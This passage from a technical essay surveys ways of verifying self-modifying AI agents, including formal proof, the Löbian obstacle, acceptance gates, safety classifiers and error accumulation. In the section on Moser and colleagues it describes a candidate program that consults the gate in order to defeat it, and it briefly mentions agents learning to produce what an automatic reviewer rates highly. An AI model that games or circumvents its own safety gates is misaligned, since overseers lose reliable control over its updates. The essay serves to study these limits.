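It is weaker for the other two. A frozen model may still be able to tell a test from real use. Engineers can make the tests more realistic, but they need a way to know when the tests are realistic enough. People can also limit the agent to tasks whose requirements they know how to specify, but that again rules out the cheaper tariff.

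Keeping every update frozen until it passes is also hard at scale. If 10,000 people use an agent that retrains itself once a day for each of them, somebody has to make 10,000 acceptance decisions a day, each about a slightly different agent. People could not do this by hand, so they would need an automatic gate, and the rules that the agent adds to its prompt would have to go through it too. The principle would be old, but the gate would have to be good enough to trust with almost no human attention. It would have to assess the full effects of training, which Irregular points out are hard to determine.

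### New principles or new instruments

Some people who call for new methods want a new principle, while others want new instruments for applying the old ones.

The 2021 argument called for new principles, under which engineers would replace the fixed verdict on a system with a degree of belief and update it whenever the system changed. It also held that design and verification might have to merge, and that the criteria for success might have to change during testing.

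Updating a belief is ordinary statistics, but a rule for how far to discount old evidence after a system changes itself would be new. The 2021 proposal was only an outline and did not include such a rule. Movable criteria are riskier, because almost any system can pass if developers can change the pass mark after seeing the results.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) also proposes a change of principle, though a milder one. It calls for "behavioral correctness", which means judging what an agent does over time against its goals and constraints. The paper acknowledges that formal methods have long dealt with programs that run indefinitely and have to keep responding, but argues that agents turn such programs from a speciality into the norm. To enforce behavioral correctness, it recommends a small trusted mechanism outside the model, such as a sandbox or monitor,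 which is close to the runtime assurance that aircraft engineers already use.

The same paper discusses regret bounds, which come from the theory of learning systems. Regret is how much worse a learner did than some standard it could have met, often the best fixed policy in hindsight. If the household agent spent £1,300 on heating over a year and the best fixed schedule would have cost £1,200, its regret is £100. A regret bound guarantees in advance that regret will stay below a certain size.

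This is attractive for systems that change, because the guarantee applies to how the system learns and does not require the system to stay the same. But researchers have studied such bounds for years, so they are not a new principle either. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* treats establishing them for agents in open environments as an unsolved problem. A bound on total regret also permits one very bad day. An agent could keep its regret under £100 in heating costs and still let the pipes freeze, unless the cost included burst pipes.

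Some calls for new methods are hard to assign to a group. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote in 2021 that "an entirely new type of T&E [test and evaluation] will be needed". The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, also quotes the commission's recommendation, which was to make testing a continuous part of development, deployment and maintenance. That would be a large change for a military service, but it mostly means doing familiar kinds of testing more often.

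Mirto and colleagues are in the second group. They consider established software testing essential and want to extend it with tools such as runtime monitors and automatically generated scenarios designed to make an agent fail. Only 14 of the 262 papers in their survey were mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time, which is the problem that matters most to the argument from changing behaviour. By comparison, 105 were mainly about how agents behave. These counts do not measure the papers' quality. The topic may be neglected, or researchers may have had little reason to study it while most developers shipped frozen models.

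*Lean4Agent* (2026) calls for a more specific method. Some existing tools for building agents already check the structure of a workflow, the planned sequence of steps. For instance, they can confirm that the step that sends an email receives an address. According to the paper, current models seldom get the structure wrong, so these checks catch little. It would be more useful to check whether the address belongs to the plumber. The paper reports no known framework that formally verified both the workflow and the trajectory, the series of actions that the agent actually takes. It proposes to do this with formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof. Proof is one of the oldest kinds of evidence in engineering, so even here the novelty lies in applying it to agents.

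## The view that only mathematical proof is enough

People who hold the third view demand formal proof because it also covers the inputs that nobody thought to test.

### What a proof establishes

Suppose the household agent may set the heating only within a fixed range, such as 17 to 22 °C. Two lines are enough to specify the code that chooses the setting:

Assumption: low ≤ high

Guarantee: low ≤ setting ≤ high

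One line of code meets this specification:

setting = min(max(low, proposal), high)

The proposal is the number the language model suggests. The larger of "low" and the proposal is never below "low". The smaller of that number and "high" is never above "high", and it is never below "low" either, because neither that number nor "high" is below "low". This completes the proof, which holds for any proposal, whether 19 or minus three million.

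Like the proof for the drone, this one still holds if the model changes. If the agent rewrites this line of code, the old proof no longer applies, but the acceptance gate can require a new proof with the new code. Checking a proof is quick and mechanical, even though finding it may take a long search. Engineers therefore need to trust only the checker, which can be a small program, and not the agent that wrote the code and the proof. Such a gate could handle thousands of updates a day without human attention. It would also be sound, meaning that it would never accept code that fails the specification.

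But the proof covers only the setting. If the boiler breaks, the setting can be 19 °C while the bedroom is at 8 °C. The proof also assumes that the compiler and the processor work as documented.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, took the demand for proof as far as it can go. He designed, on paper, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The design has four parts:

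- The program: an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The machine can rewrite both.
- The utility function: a formula for what the machine is trying to maximise. Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. For the household agent, the reward might be comfort minus cost.
- The axioms: formal descriptions of the hardware, the initial program, the utility function and whatever is known about the environment.
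- The proof searcher: a procedure that tries out short programs whose output is a proof. It gives each of these programs a share of the search time that depends on a probability assigned in advance. The searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording a fact about the machine's own memory, so it cannot write down an invalid step.

A rewrite then happens as follows:

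1. The searcher produces a candidate rewrite, which is itself a program.
2. It looks for a proof that u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t), where u is the utility function.
3. If it finds one, the machine checks that there is still enough time before t.
4. At time t, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace everything in the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality, the value of not switching, includes every better rewrite the machine might find later, because a machine that does not switch keeps searching. Suppose the household agent finds a heating schedule that would save £50 a year, but installing it would interrupt a search that will soon find a saving of £200. The inequality is then false, so the agent cannot prove it and keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", by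 which he means that making the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for another one, provided that the axioms are consistent.

This is optimal only relative to the utility function and the axioms, and the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber accepts this. Some improvements are easy to prove, such as his example of a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to make. But if the household agent found a better way to guess when the family will come home, it could prove that this was an improvement only if its axioms already described the family's habits rather well.

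Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much either if no proof exists. This is not very convincing, because engineers routinely adopt improvements on evidence that falls short of proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named after his Gödel machine, relies on benchmark scores rather than proof.

### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that repeatedly rewrites itself must decide whether to trust a new version that will use proofs to make its own decisions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that the most straightforward way to formalise this trust conflicts with a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

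Let T be a consistent proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means "if T proves φ, then φ is true", so it says that T's proofs of φ can be trusted. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, the theorem implies that T can prove this formula only if it can already prove φ. For example, if T could prove the formula for the statement 0 = 1, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

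The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Gödel showed how to construct such sentences in arithmetic. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T can reason as follows:

1. If T proves L, then T also proves "if T proves L, then φ", because the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L.
3. Combining these, if T proves L, then T proves φ.
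4. By the supposition, if T proves φ, then φ is true. So if T proves L, then φ is true.
5. Step 4 is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
6. T can confirm that it has proved L, and by step 4 this gives φ.

Suppose the household agent acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and it designs a much faster replacement that follows the same rule. Before handing over, the old agent tries to prove that everything the new one does will be safe. It can prove that the new agent will take an action only if T proves the action safe. But it also needs to prove, for every action the new agent might take, that if T proves the action safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. If T could prove it for every action, T would also prove that turning off the heating during a hard frost is safe.

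The old agent could avoid the problem by working out each of the new agent's actions in advance and proving each one safe, but this would defeat the purpose if the new agent is supposed to find actions that the old one couldn't. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* addresses this case, in which an agent must reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. The problem also applies to reasoners with limited memory and speed, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for them.

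Researchers have proposed several ways round the obstacle, and each has a cost:

- Give each successor a weaker proof system. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is trustworthy, so the old agent can approve the new one. But each version can then prove less than the one before it, which is a strange result for a system that is meant to improve.
- Restrict the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the new agent think but not act, so that it becomes a theorem-proving assistant to the old one. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean putting some of its code off limits. The agent then can't improve that code.
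- Change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. Löb's theorem follows from a few assumptions about provability, such as the one in step 2, together with sentences that refer to themselves. Any logic that escapes has to give up at least one of these, and most standard models of rational agents rely on the assumptions.
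- Settle for less ambitious agents. In a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one participant describes agents that can provably approve successors like themselves. Some of these agents accept any outcome that is good enough, and others only try to improve on a fallback plan. Neither kind looks for the best plan.
- Use probabilities. The obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. The agent's trust in its successor is then a belief that later evidence could overturn, so people who wanted certainty have to do without it.

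A careless way around the obstacle can create a worse problem. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, showed that an agent that trusts its successors too easily may put off an important task forever. Suppose the household agent has to insulate the pipes at some point. On Monday, it proves that Tuesday's version will make sure the job gets done, so it does nothing. Tuesday's version reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and the pipes are never insulated, even though each version has followed its rule.

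The obstacle is less serious for engineers who keep the proof checker outside the agent, because they can review the checker themselves and don't need the agent to prove that it is trustworthy. It is also still possible to prove that a particular successor keeps the heating setting between 17 and 22 °C, because that proof depends on one line of the successor's code and not on how well the successor reasons. The obstacle becomes serious again if the agent tries to replace the checker with a more powerful one, or if a successor is safe only because it reasons well.

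### Proofs about code that changes

Researchers have long proved properties of self-modifying programs. The usual verification methods assume that a program's instructions stay fixed in memory while it runs. Cai, Shao and Vaynberg dropped that assumption in *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007). They treated instructions as data that the program can read and overwrite, so a proof has to track which instructions are in memory at each point. They used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to confirm that their method was sound. They then verified working examples, including programs that generate new code as they run.

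In these examples, a programmer had decided beforehand how the code would change. The work shows that self-modification does not by itself rule out proof, but it leaves open what to do when a program makes changes that nobody planned.

CryptOpt, a tool for speeding up cryptographic code, changes code at random and uses proof to decide whether to accept the result. It starts from the output of Fiat Cryptography, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its code computes the right mathematical functions. All the major web browsers use code from this compiler. After standard tools translated the code into processor instructions, however, it was much slower than the best hand-written versions. CryptOpt makes random changes to the instructions, such as altering their order, runs each variant on the hardware and keeps the fastest. A separate checker must then prove that this variant computes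 the same function as the original.

The checker has its own formal proof, so nobody needs to trust the random search. The method has set speed records for some algorithms on some hardware. One of its developers argues that a language model could replace the random search. The model would propose candidates and the checker would reject the incorrect ones. He also thinks automated search could use proof to select new AI agents, because a proof can be checked quickly and covers every situation in the specification. Anyone who doubted the result could recheck the proof without repeating the search.

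This argument is strong when the requirement is "the same function, but faster", but how far it applies to agents is much less clear. The developer himself warns that proving a system meets the wrong specification can leave people worse off by giving them false confidence, and he considers writing specifications for powerful agents an unsolved problem.

### Contracts for self-evolving agents

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, have applied the idea to agents that contain language models. The user writes a specification, and a planner, which is itself a language model, tries to write an agent that meets it. The planner works in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that each program meets its specification. The process has four stages:

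1. The planner wraps each call to a model in an output contract, which is a condition that the output must satisfy. It also writes a fallback, an ordinary program that Dafny must prove always satisfies the contract.
2. The planner writes a complete agent that uses these wrapped calls.
3. Dafny tries to prove that the agent meets the user's specification, relying on the contracts and not on anything inside the models. If the proof fails, the planner gets an error report and tries again.
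4. SEVerA trains the models inside the agent to do the task better, where it has access to their weights.

When the finished agent calls a model, the wrapper checks the output against the contract. If the output fails, the wrapper sends the model a description of what was wrong and retries, up to five times in the experiments. If every attempt fails, the fallback supplies the output.

The contract holds whatever the model's weights are, so training can't break the proof. In one task, SEVerA had to recover an unknown formula from noisy data. The specification required the answer to be at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1, and at least √x for x above 1. The planner proposed the formula a·x^d, in which two small neural networks choose a and d. The contracts keep a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. Every choice within those ranges meets the specification, so Dafny could verify the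 program before training began. Training then produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, very close to the true formula, √(1.23x).

The contracts also made agents more useful. One benchmark simulates airline customer service, with rules about refunds and booking changes. A small language model on its own broke the rules in 68.4% of conversations and resolved 13.2% of requests. Agents that SEVerA produced without the specification resolved 44.7% but still broke the rules in 25.5% of conversations. With the specification, the agent broke no rules and resolved 52.6%. Banerjee and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the search, because ruling out shortcuts leads the planner to better agents.

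The airline test had fewer than 40 conversations, so the success rates are rough. The same checker defined the rules, enforced them and counted the violations, so a count of zero confirms that the mechanism works but cannot reveal a bad rule. An agent that obeys the rules is also not necessarily helpful. The airline agent left almost half the requests unresolved and had to use a fallback in 21.6% of cases. On its own, the fallback resolved only 5.4%.

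In another experiment, SEVerA trained a model to turn school maths problems into formulas. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 66.0%, and every output still satisfied the grammar required by the specification. This is direct evidence that a proof can still hold after a model's weights change. The proof does not guarantee that the answers are right, because a formula can be grammatical and still solve the problem incorrectly.

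The guarantee also depends on things that SEVerA does not verify. Users have to supply correct axioms and descriptions of the library functions, and the tool that translates Dafny into Python has to work properly. For example, Banerjee and colleagues print an axiom stating that, for any x up to 1, raising x to a higher power never gives a larger result. This is true for x between 0 and 1, but the axiom as printed also covers negative numbers. If x is −2, it implies that (−2)², which is 4, is no greater than −2. The formula in the example uses the axiom only for positive x, so the error does no harm there, but in other cases a false axiom could let a verifier approve a bad program with a valid proof.

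SEVerA avoids the Löbian obstacle because the agents cannot rewrite Dafny or the user's specification. This is similar to the workaround of putting part of the code off limits. The restriction seems to limit a customer service agent only modestly, but it would be a greater limit on an AI researcher whose job included designing better verification tools.

### Guaranteed safe AI

SEVerA's specifications concern text, formulas and calls to software tools, all of which a program can check exactly. Most people who want proof care more about what an AI system does to the world. Dalrymple and colleagues set out a programme for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They proposed that developers establish safety with three components:

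- A world model: a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
- A specification: a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier: a procedure that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

For the household agent, the world model might consist of equations for how quickly each room gains and loses heat. The specification might be that no bedroom falls below 16 °C. The verifier would then have to prove that the agent's decisions keep every bedroom at or above that temperature in any weather the model allows.

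The drone in the section on existing practice already fits this pattern. Its world model consists of limits on acceleration and braking, its specification is the airfield boundary, and a few lines of algebra serve as its verifier. The programme aims to do the same for much more capable systems in much more complicated surroundings.

Critics mostly accept that the proof would be valid but doubt that people can get the world model and the specification right. Suppose the equations assume that the windows are closed, and a child leaves one open on a freezing night. The bedroom drops to 11 °C even though the proof is valid, because it applies only to a house with closed windows. An agent that uses the internet would need a world model that included other people and other software, some of which might be trying to mislead it, and nobody has equations for their behavior.

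Supporters can reply that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen, as the drone's model does when it assumes the worst acceleration. A more cautious model makes the guarantee more believable, but often limits what anyone can guarantee. If the household's engineers included open windows in their model, for example, no agent could guarantee 16 °C, because the boiler isn't powerful enough to keep the bedrooms that warm with the windows open. The engineers would have to settle for a weaker specification, such as running the heating at full power whenever a bedroom is below 16 °C.

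Another reply is that engineers can watch for signs that the world model is wrong. If a bedroom is cooling faster than the equations allow, a monitor can alert the family or switch to a fallback. This is sensible, but it relies on runtime assurance again, so the monitor must still detect trouble in time.

Another problem is that a specification can be precise and still omit something important. "No bedroom below 16 °C" permits the agent to keep the bedrooms at 35 °C all summer. The engineers can add an upper limit and then discover that they forgot humidity, noise or the cost of electricity. Supporters reply that a specification only has to exclude seriously harmful outcomes, not describe everything people value. This is reasonable for a heating system, where the list of serious harms is fairly short. Excluding serious harms is harder for a general-purpose agent, because people would have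 to define harms such as deception or an unacceptable loss of human control precisely enough for a verifier to use.

As of 2026, SEVerA illustrates both the progress on verified agents and how much of the programme remains. The verifier works, and the agent can change a great deal without invalidating the proof. But SEVerA's world model is very small. In the airline benchmark, the proof covers whether each call to a software tool follows the rules, given the calls before it, but not whether the passenger gets home.

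## The view that no general verification is possible

The fourth view starts from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, then no checker can finish and correctly answer whether a program has that property for every program it might be given.

"Never sets the heating above 22 °C" is such a property. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program has it. Take any program X, and write a new program that first runs X with no access to the heating, then sets the heating to 30 °C. The new program breaks the limit if X eventually finishes, and keeps to it if X runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether X finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every X, so the checker can't exist.

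Rice's theorem concerns a program's behaviour, so a checker can still decide whether a program has fewer than 100 lines. The theorem also concerns only checkers that have to work for every program, so particular programs can still be verified. For example, the proof in the previous section that the one-line program keeps the heating setting within its limits took only a few sentences. Rice's theorem also applies to ordinary software, and engineers have verified some of it.

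### A candidate that consults the gate

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of reasoning to the acceptance gate. An ideal automatic gate would always reach a decision, accept only genuine improvements (soundness), and accept every genuine improvement (completeness). They proved that no gate can do all three for every possible candidate.

Their proof constructs a candidate that defeats the gate. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it turns on the heating when a bedroom gets too cold, and 0 if it doesn't. The incumbent never turns on the heating, so it scores 0. The candidate contains a copy of the gate, and when the bedroom gets cold it does the following:

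1. It runs the gate on the incumbent and on its own code, to find out whether the gate accepts it as the replacement.
2. If the gate accepts it, it leaves the heating off.
3. If the gate rejects it, it turns the heating on.

If the gate accepts this candidate, the heating stays off and the candidate scores 0, no better than the incumbent, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects the candidate, the heating comes on and the candidate scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement and is not complete.

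The candidate needs its own code for step 1, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The argument also assumes that the gate always halts. If the gate ran forever on this candidate, the candidate would never get past step 1, and the gate would never give a wrong answer.

Moser and colleagues describe the ingredients of the proof as classical, and the result for a single gate as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. The contributions they claim as new are the formal model of an agent that updates itself through a gate, the explicit candidate (Rice's theorem establishes only that no perfect checker exists), and several further results. One of these concerns a task that looks easier than judging every candidate. The gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, and it may read the code of the program that generates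 the list. This is also impossible in general, because the generator can propose one self-referential candidate and fill the rest of the list with copies of the incumbent.

Some obvious repairs also fail. Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help, because if such a gate were wrong at most a third of the time, an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and adopt the more likely verdict. That program would be the perfect gate that can't exist. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists, and an agent may learn to predict the gate's verdicts from the gate's past decisions. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a human, but the human may be wrong.

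Nobody would write this candidate for any practical purpose. It is easier to imagine a milder version in which an agent learns what its automatic reviewer rates highly and produces that instead of better work. The theorem does not show how often this happens, and Moser and colleagues do not claim that any particular system is broken.

### How a bounded score can mislead

The same paper proposes avoiding this problem by judging candidates on their behavior within fixed limits instead of with unlimited time. The gate allows each candidate a fixed number of steps, considers a fixed number of proposals, and limits the time for generating each one. It runs them all and returns the first candidate that beats the incumbent within those limits. This procedure always finishes. It never accepts a candidate that isn't better on the bounded score, and if any of the proposals is better, it finds one.

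The self-referential candidate now does no harm. It would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than any one candidate is allowed, so it times out and scores 0.

Real gates already work roughly like this, since benchmarks usually have a time limit and people test only a finite number of proposals. But the guarantee covers only the bounded score, and Moser and colleagues show that the true score can fall while the bounded one rises. Suppose there are ten tasks, each with a one-minute limit. The original agent solves all ten but always takes slightly more than a minute. Each update makes the agent fast enough to solve one more task within the limit but unable to solve another at all.

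| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Update 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Update 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Update 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Update 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Update 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, correctly according to the bounded score, but the agent can now do only half of what it could do at the start. This happens without self-reference or any attempt to deceive. Comparing every version with the original, as the FDA's change control plans do, would not help if both took the same timed test, because the last version beats the original 5 to 0.

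Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. In this example, two minutes per task would expose the loss. But whoever sets the limit has to make it longer than the delay without knowing how long the delay is. It is also an open question how fast the true score can fall if the agent adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

### The trade-off when a classifier is the gate

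These proofs rely on programs built specifically for them. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) uses statistics to derive a limit that needs no such programs. The gate is a classifier that labels a proposed change to a system's weights "safe" or "unsafe" based on some of the change's features. Some safe changes match unsafe ones on those features, so a stricter classifier accepts fewer of both.

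The limit depends on how quickly the safe ones disappear. Suppose the classifier gives every change a safety rating. The ratings of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of the same width, and the average safe change rates one standard deviation higher than the average unsafe one. If the classifier may accept a share δ of the unsafe changes, the largest share of safe changes that it can accept is

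Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + 1)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A classifier that accepts 16% of unsafe changes can accept half of the safe ones. If it may accept only one unsafe change in a million, Φ⁻¹(δ) is about −4.75. Adding 1 gives −3.75, and Φ(−3.75) is about 0.000087, so the classifier can accept only 87 in every million safe changes.

Scrivens applies this to a run of a million steps with a risk budget of 1, so the values of δ for all the steps add up to 1. The best policy spreads the budget evenly, making δ one in a million at each step. Even if all million proposals were safe, the classifier would accept only about 87 of them.

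A gate that verifies changes would accept about 500,000 changes, according to the same paper. Somebody first has to establish that the system is safe with its current weights, and by what margin m. Let L be the most that the system's behaviour can shift for each unit of change in the weights. The gate measures each change and accepts it if it is smaller than m/L, because a change that small can't use up the margin. As long as m and L are right, the gate never accepts an unsafe change and needs none of the risk budget. The 500,000 figure assumes that half of all safe changes are small enough to pass.

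In the paper's own tests, 28.6% and 35.2% of changes passed. That would still leave the verifier far ahead, with around 300,000 acceptances.

The size of the changes is a much bigger problem. Scrivens reports experiments on both kinds of gate in a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026). For a simulated robot whose controller has 240 parameters, about half of random changes pass the verifier if each parameter typically moves by 0.00033. (This is inconsistent with another passage in the paper, where all 500 changes of that size passed.) Scrivens tested the classifiers on changes about 30 times larger. Fewer than one in a million changes of that size would pass the verifier, so it would probably accept none over a million steps.

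The classifiers would do badly there too. The figure of 87 is based on a gap of one standard deviation between safe and unsafe changes, but Scrivens measured gaps of 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations in three other simulated robots. Even with a gap of 0.09, the formula allows fewer than two acceptances in a million steps. So neither headline figure applies to these robots when they make changes of ordinary size.

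The 500,000 acceptances all lie within the same small region around the starting weights, so they don't amount to 500,000 steps forward. To go further, someone has to establish the system's safety again at a new starting point. Scrivens did this ten times for the 240-parameter robot, improving the robot's performance by about 10%.

Scrivens concludes that safety gates should be built on verification rather than classification. This contrast is a little misleading, because the verifier also accepts some changes and rejects others. It escapes the limit because somebody has already shown that a certain region contains no unsafe changes. The limit assumes that the classifier can't pick out any such region from the features it sees.

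Both papers are preprints by a single author, and the tested systems are small. The values of L are proven only for networks of up to 17,408 parameters. Even in the robot tests, one of five runs of an experiment with added obstacles let through six unsafe changes in 400 checks. Scrivens also fine-tuned about 1.3 million of the 7.6 billion parameters in a language model, using estimates of L. The final model passed a safety check of 10 prompts. In a second run with a check of 50 prompts, the gate accepted about three quarters of the training steps without using the check, and the final model did not pass.

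The limit also assumes that changes vary continuously, as changes to weights do. It doesn't directly apply to scaffold edits, because those are changes to text.

### From unverifiable to restricted

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, drew a much broader conclusion in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), calling artificial intelligence "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe". Anyone who trusts a proof also has to trust whatever checked it. The checker might contain a mistake, so it needs its own checker, and so on. The chain usually ends with a person, whom nobody knows how to verify. Yampolskiy also suggested, without proving it, that a system becomes harder to verify and control as it becomes more capable.

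The problem that every checker must itself be checked applies equally to AI, the software in a railway signal and any theorem in a textbook. Yampolskiy accepts that people can have as much assurance as they are willing to put resources into getting, though never certainty. He says that his own argument is not guaranteed to be correct, "but probably is". People act on assurance short of certainty all the time, and nothing in his argument shows why AI should have to meet a higher standard.

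*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), another single-author preprint, makes a more formal case by applying Rice's theorem to whether a safe system will remain safe after it next changes itself. This is also a property of behaviour, so under fairly mild conditions no algorithm can decide it for every system. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified to stay safe, and that such a system is no longer general.

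The paper also rejects two possible ways around the problem. First, real computers are finite, so a checker could in principle try every state of a given machine, but Gumbau Mezquita points out that this can take impossibly long. Chess, which is also finite, has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. And no algorithm can decide whether a safety requirement holds across all possible finite machines. Second, another AI could supervise the first, but a supervisor capable enough to understand everything a general system does is itself a general system and needs its own supervisor.

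Neither author makes a full case for restricting AI. Yampolskiy tells readers to "act accordingly", while Gumbau Mezquita calls methods of containment "mandatory structural sacrifices" but does not propose a policy. Their arguments could easily be extended to conclude that people should build only limited systems if nobody can verify that a general, self-modifying one will stay safe.

The argument is weakest in its claim that behaviour must stop changing. The theorem rules out a method that works for every system, but a proof about one particular system is still possible. The household agent could rewrite its heating schedule every week for ever, and the proof that its setting stays within the limits would still hold. SEVerA is a more realistic counterexample, because its proofs still held after training.

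Gumbau Mezquita partly allows for this. The theorem applies only if the system's way of modifying itself would turn at least one safe system into an unsafe one. Engineers may be able to avoid that by permitting only a small, fixed set of changes, though the system could then improve itself less. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that a system may be safe even if nobody can certify it.

Anyone who requires a guarantee has to restrict either the system or what the guarantee covers. Theorems about programs can't settle whether to require one, because that depends on how much harm the system could do and what else is known about it.

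### What a cautious gate gives up

A gate can stay sound by rejecting whatever it can't check, but a gate that rejected everything would be sound but useless. A gate that demands a proof of improvement, like the Gödel machine's, does better, though Moser and colleagues show that it must still miss infinitely many genuine improvements. Even a gate that missed only one improvement in a billion would miss infinitely many. The share of useful changes the gate rejects matters in practice, but the theorem doesn't quantify it.

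The limited evidence suggests that the share depends on whether the proposals are designed to pass. Scrivens's random changes were not designed to pass. At the larger size, about 19% of the changes to the 240-parameter robot were safe, but the verifier would have rejected practically all of them. When a program chose its steps to stay inside the verified region, the gate accepted all 200 steps, but the robot's performance improved by only about 3%.

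SEVerA's planner wrote its agents to satisfy the verifier, and in the airline test the strict specification raised the share of requests they resolved. Caution doesn't seem to have made the agents less useful there, although airline rules are unusually easy to write down.

The drawback is also smaller if the gate doesn't have to prove that a change is an improvement. CryptOpt, for instance, requires proof that new code is correct but only measures its speed. A gate for the household agent could likewise require proof that the setting stays within its limits, and use an ordinary trial to see whether a new schedule saves money. If the trial's result is wrong, the family wastes some money, but the setting still stays within its limits.

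Gumbau Mezquita describes what several other restrictions cost:

- Proof before every action: the agent can't take a safe action if the proof is too long.
- A short planning horizon: the agent can't take account of distant consequences. It might skip the boiler's autumn service because the house is warm this week.
- Isolation: an agent with no network connection can't change the electricity tariff or email the plumber.
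- A pause for verification after each change: the system is unavailable while somebody checks it. If it keeps running instead, it acts for a time in a version that nobody has verified.

The pause may be acceptable if changes are rare, but changes to weights may not be rare. Scrivens also derived a formula for L in language models. For a model with about 7 billion parameters, the region the formula guarantees has room for only about two steps of fine-tuning before somebody has to establish the model's safety again. A successor trained from scratch would start well outside that region.

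## Whether a series of self-made changes can be accepted safely

Proving that a change is an improvement is hard, so acceptance gates usually rely on tests, which can be wrong. One error may not matter much, but a system that keeps modifying itself has to test every change, and each accepted change is the starting point for the next, so errors can accumulate.

### How errors build up

Suppose the household agent proposes a new heating schedule every week, and a test compares it with the current one. The test accepts a useless schedule 5% of the time, an error rate many scientists would be happy with for a single experiment. If the agent's next 20 schedules are all useless and the tests are independent, the chance that the test rejects all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that it accepts at least one is about 64%. After 100 useless schedules, that chance is over 99%.

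Engineers who know they will run 20 tests can keep the chance of any error in the whole series to at most 5% by limiting the error rate of each test to 0.25%. Choosing that limit is harder with a self-modifying system, because engineers may not know how many changes it will propose.

The calculation also holds only if every test uses fresh data. If the family keeps testing schedules on records of the same 100 winter days, the agent may build on schedules that only happen to suit those days. The score can then keep rising even if the schedules are no better on other days.

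Performance can also decline without any testing errors if the gate accepts candidates that are slightly worse than the current version. Twenty changes that each lose one point add up to a loss of 20 points. Statisticians call this problem "bio-creep" in drug trials, where a new drug may be approved if it is not much worse than the last one approved.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated bio-creep in diagnostic software. Each update made the software 2.5 percentage points worse at either detecting a disease or clearing healthy patients, and 1.25 points better at the other. The updates alternated between the two, so every pair left the software 1.25 points worse at both. The gate allowed a loss of up to 5 points on one measure if the other improved, so each update met its rules. When the gate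 compared each update with the last approved version, both measures fell from about 79% to 72%.

Comparing each update with the original version, as the FDA's change control plans do, kept both rates at about 78%. But this comparison can also let software get worse after it has improved. In another simulation, the software started at about 70% on both measures, improved for a while, and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. By then, almost any update could beat the original, so the gate approved about 42 updates, many of them worse than versions it had already approved. The software finished at 75%, compared with 80% when the gate checked each update against every approved version.

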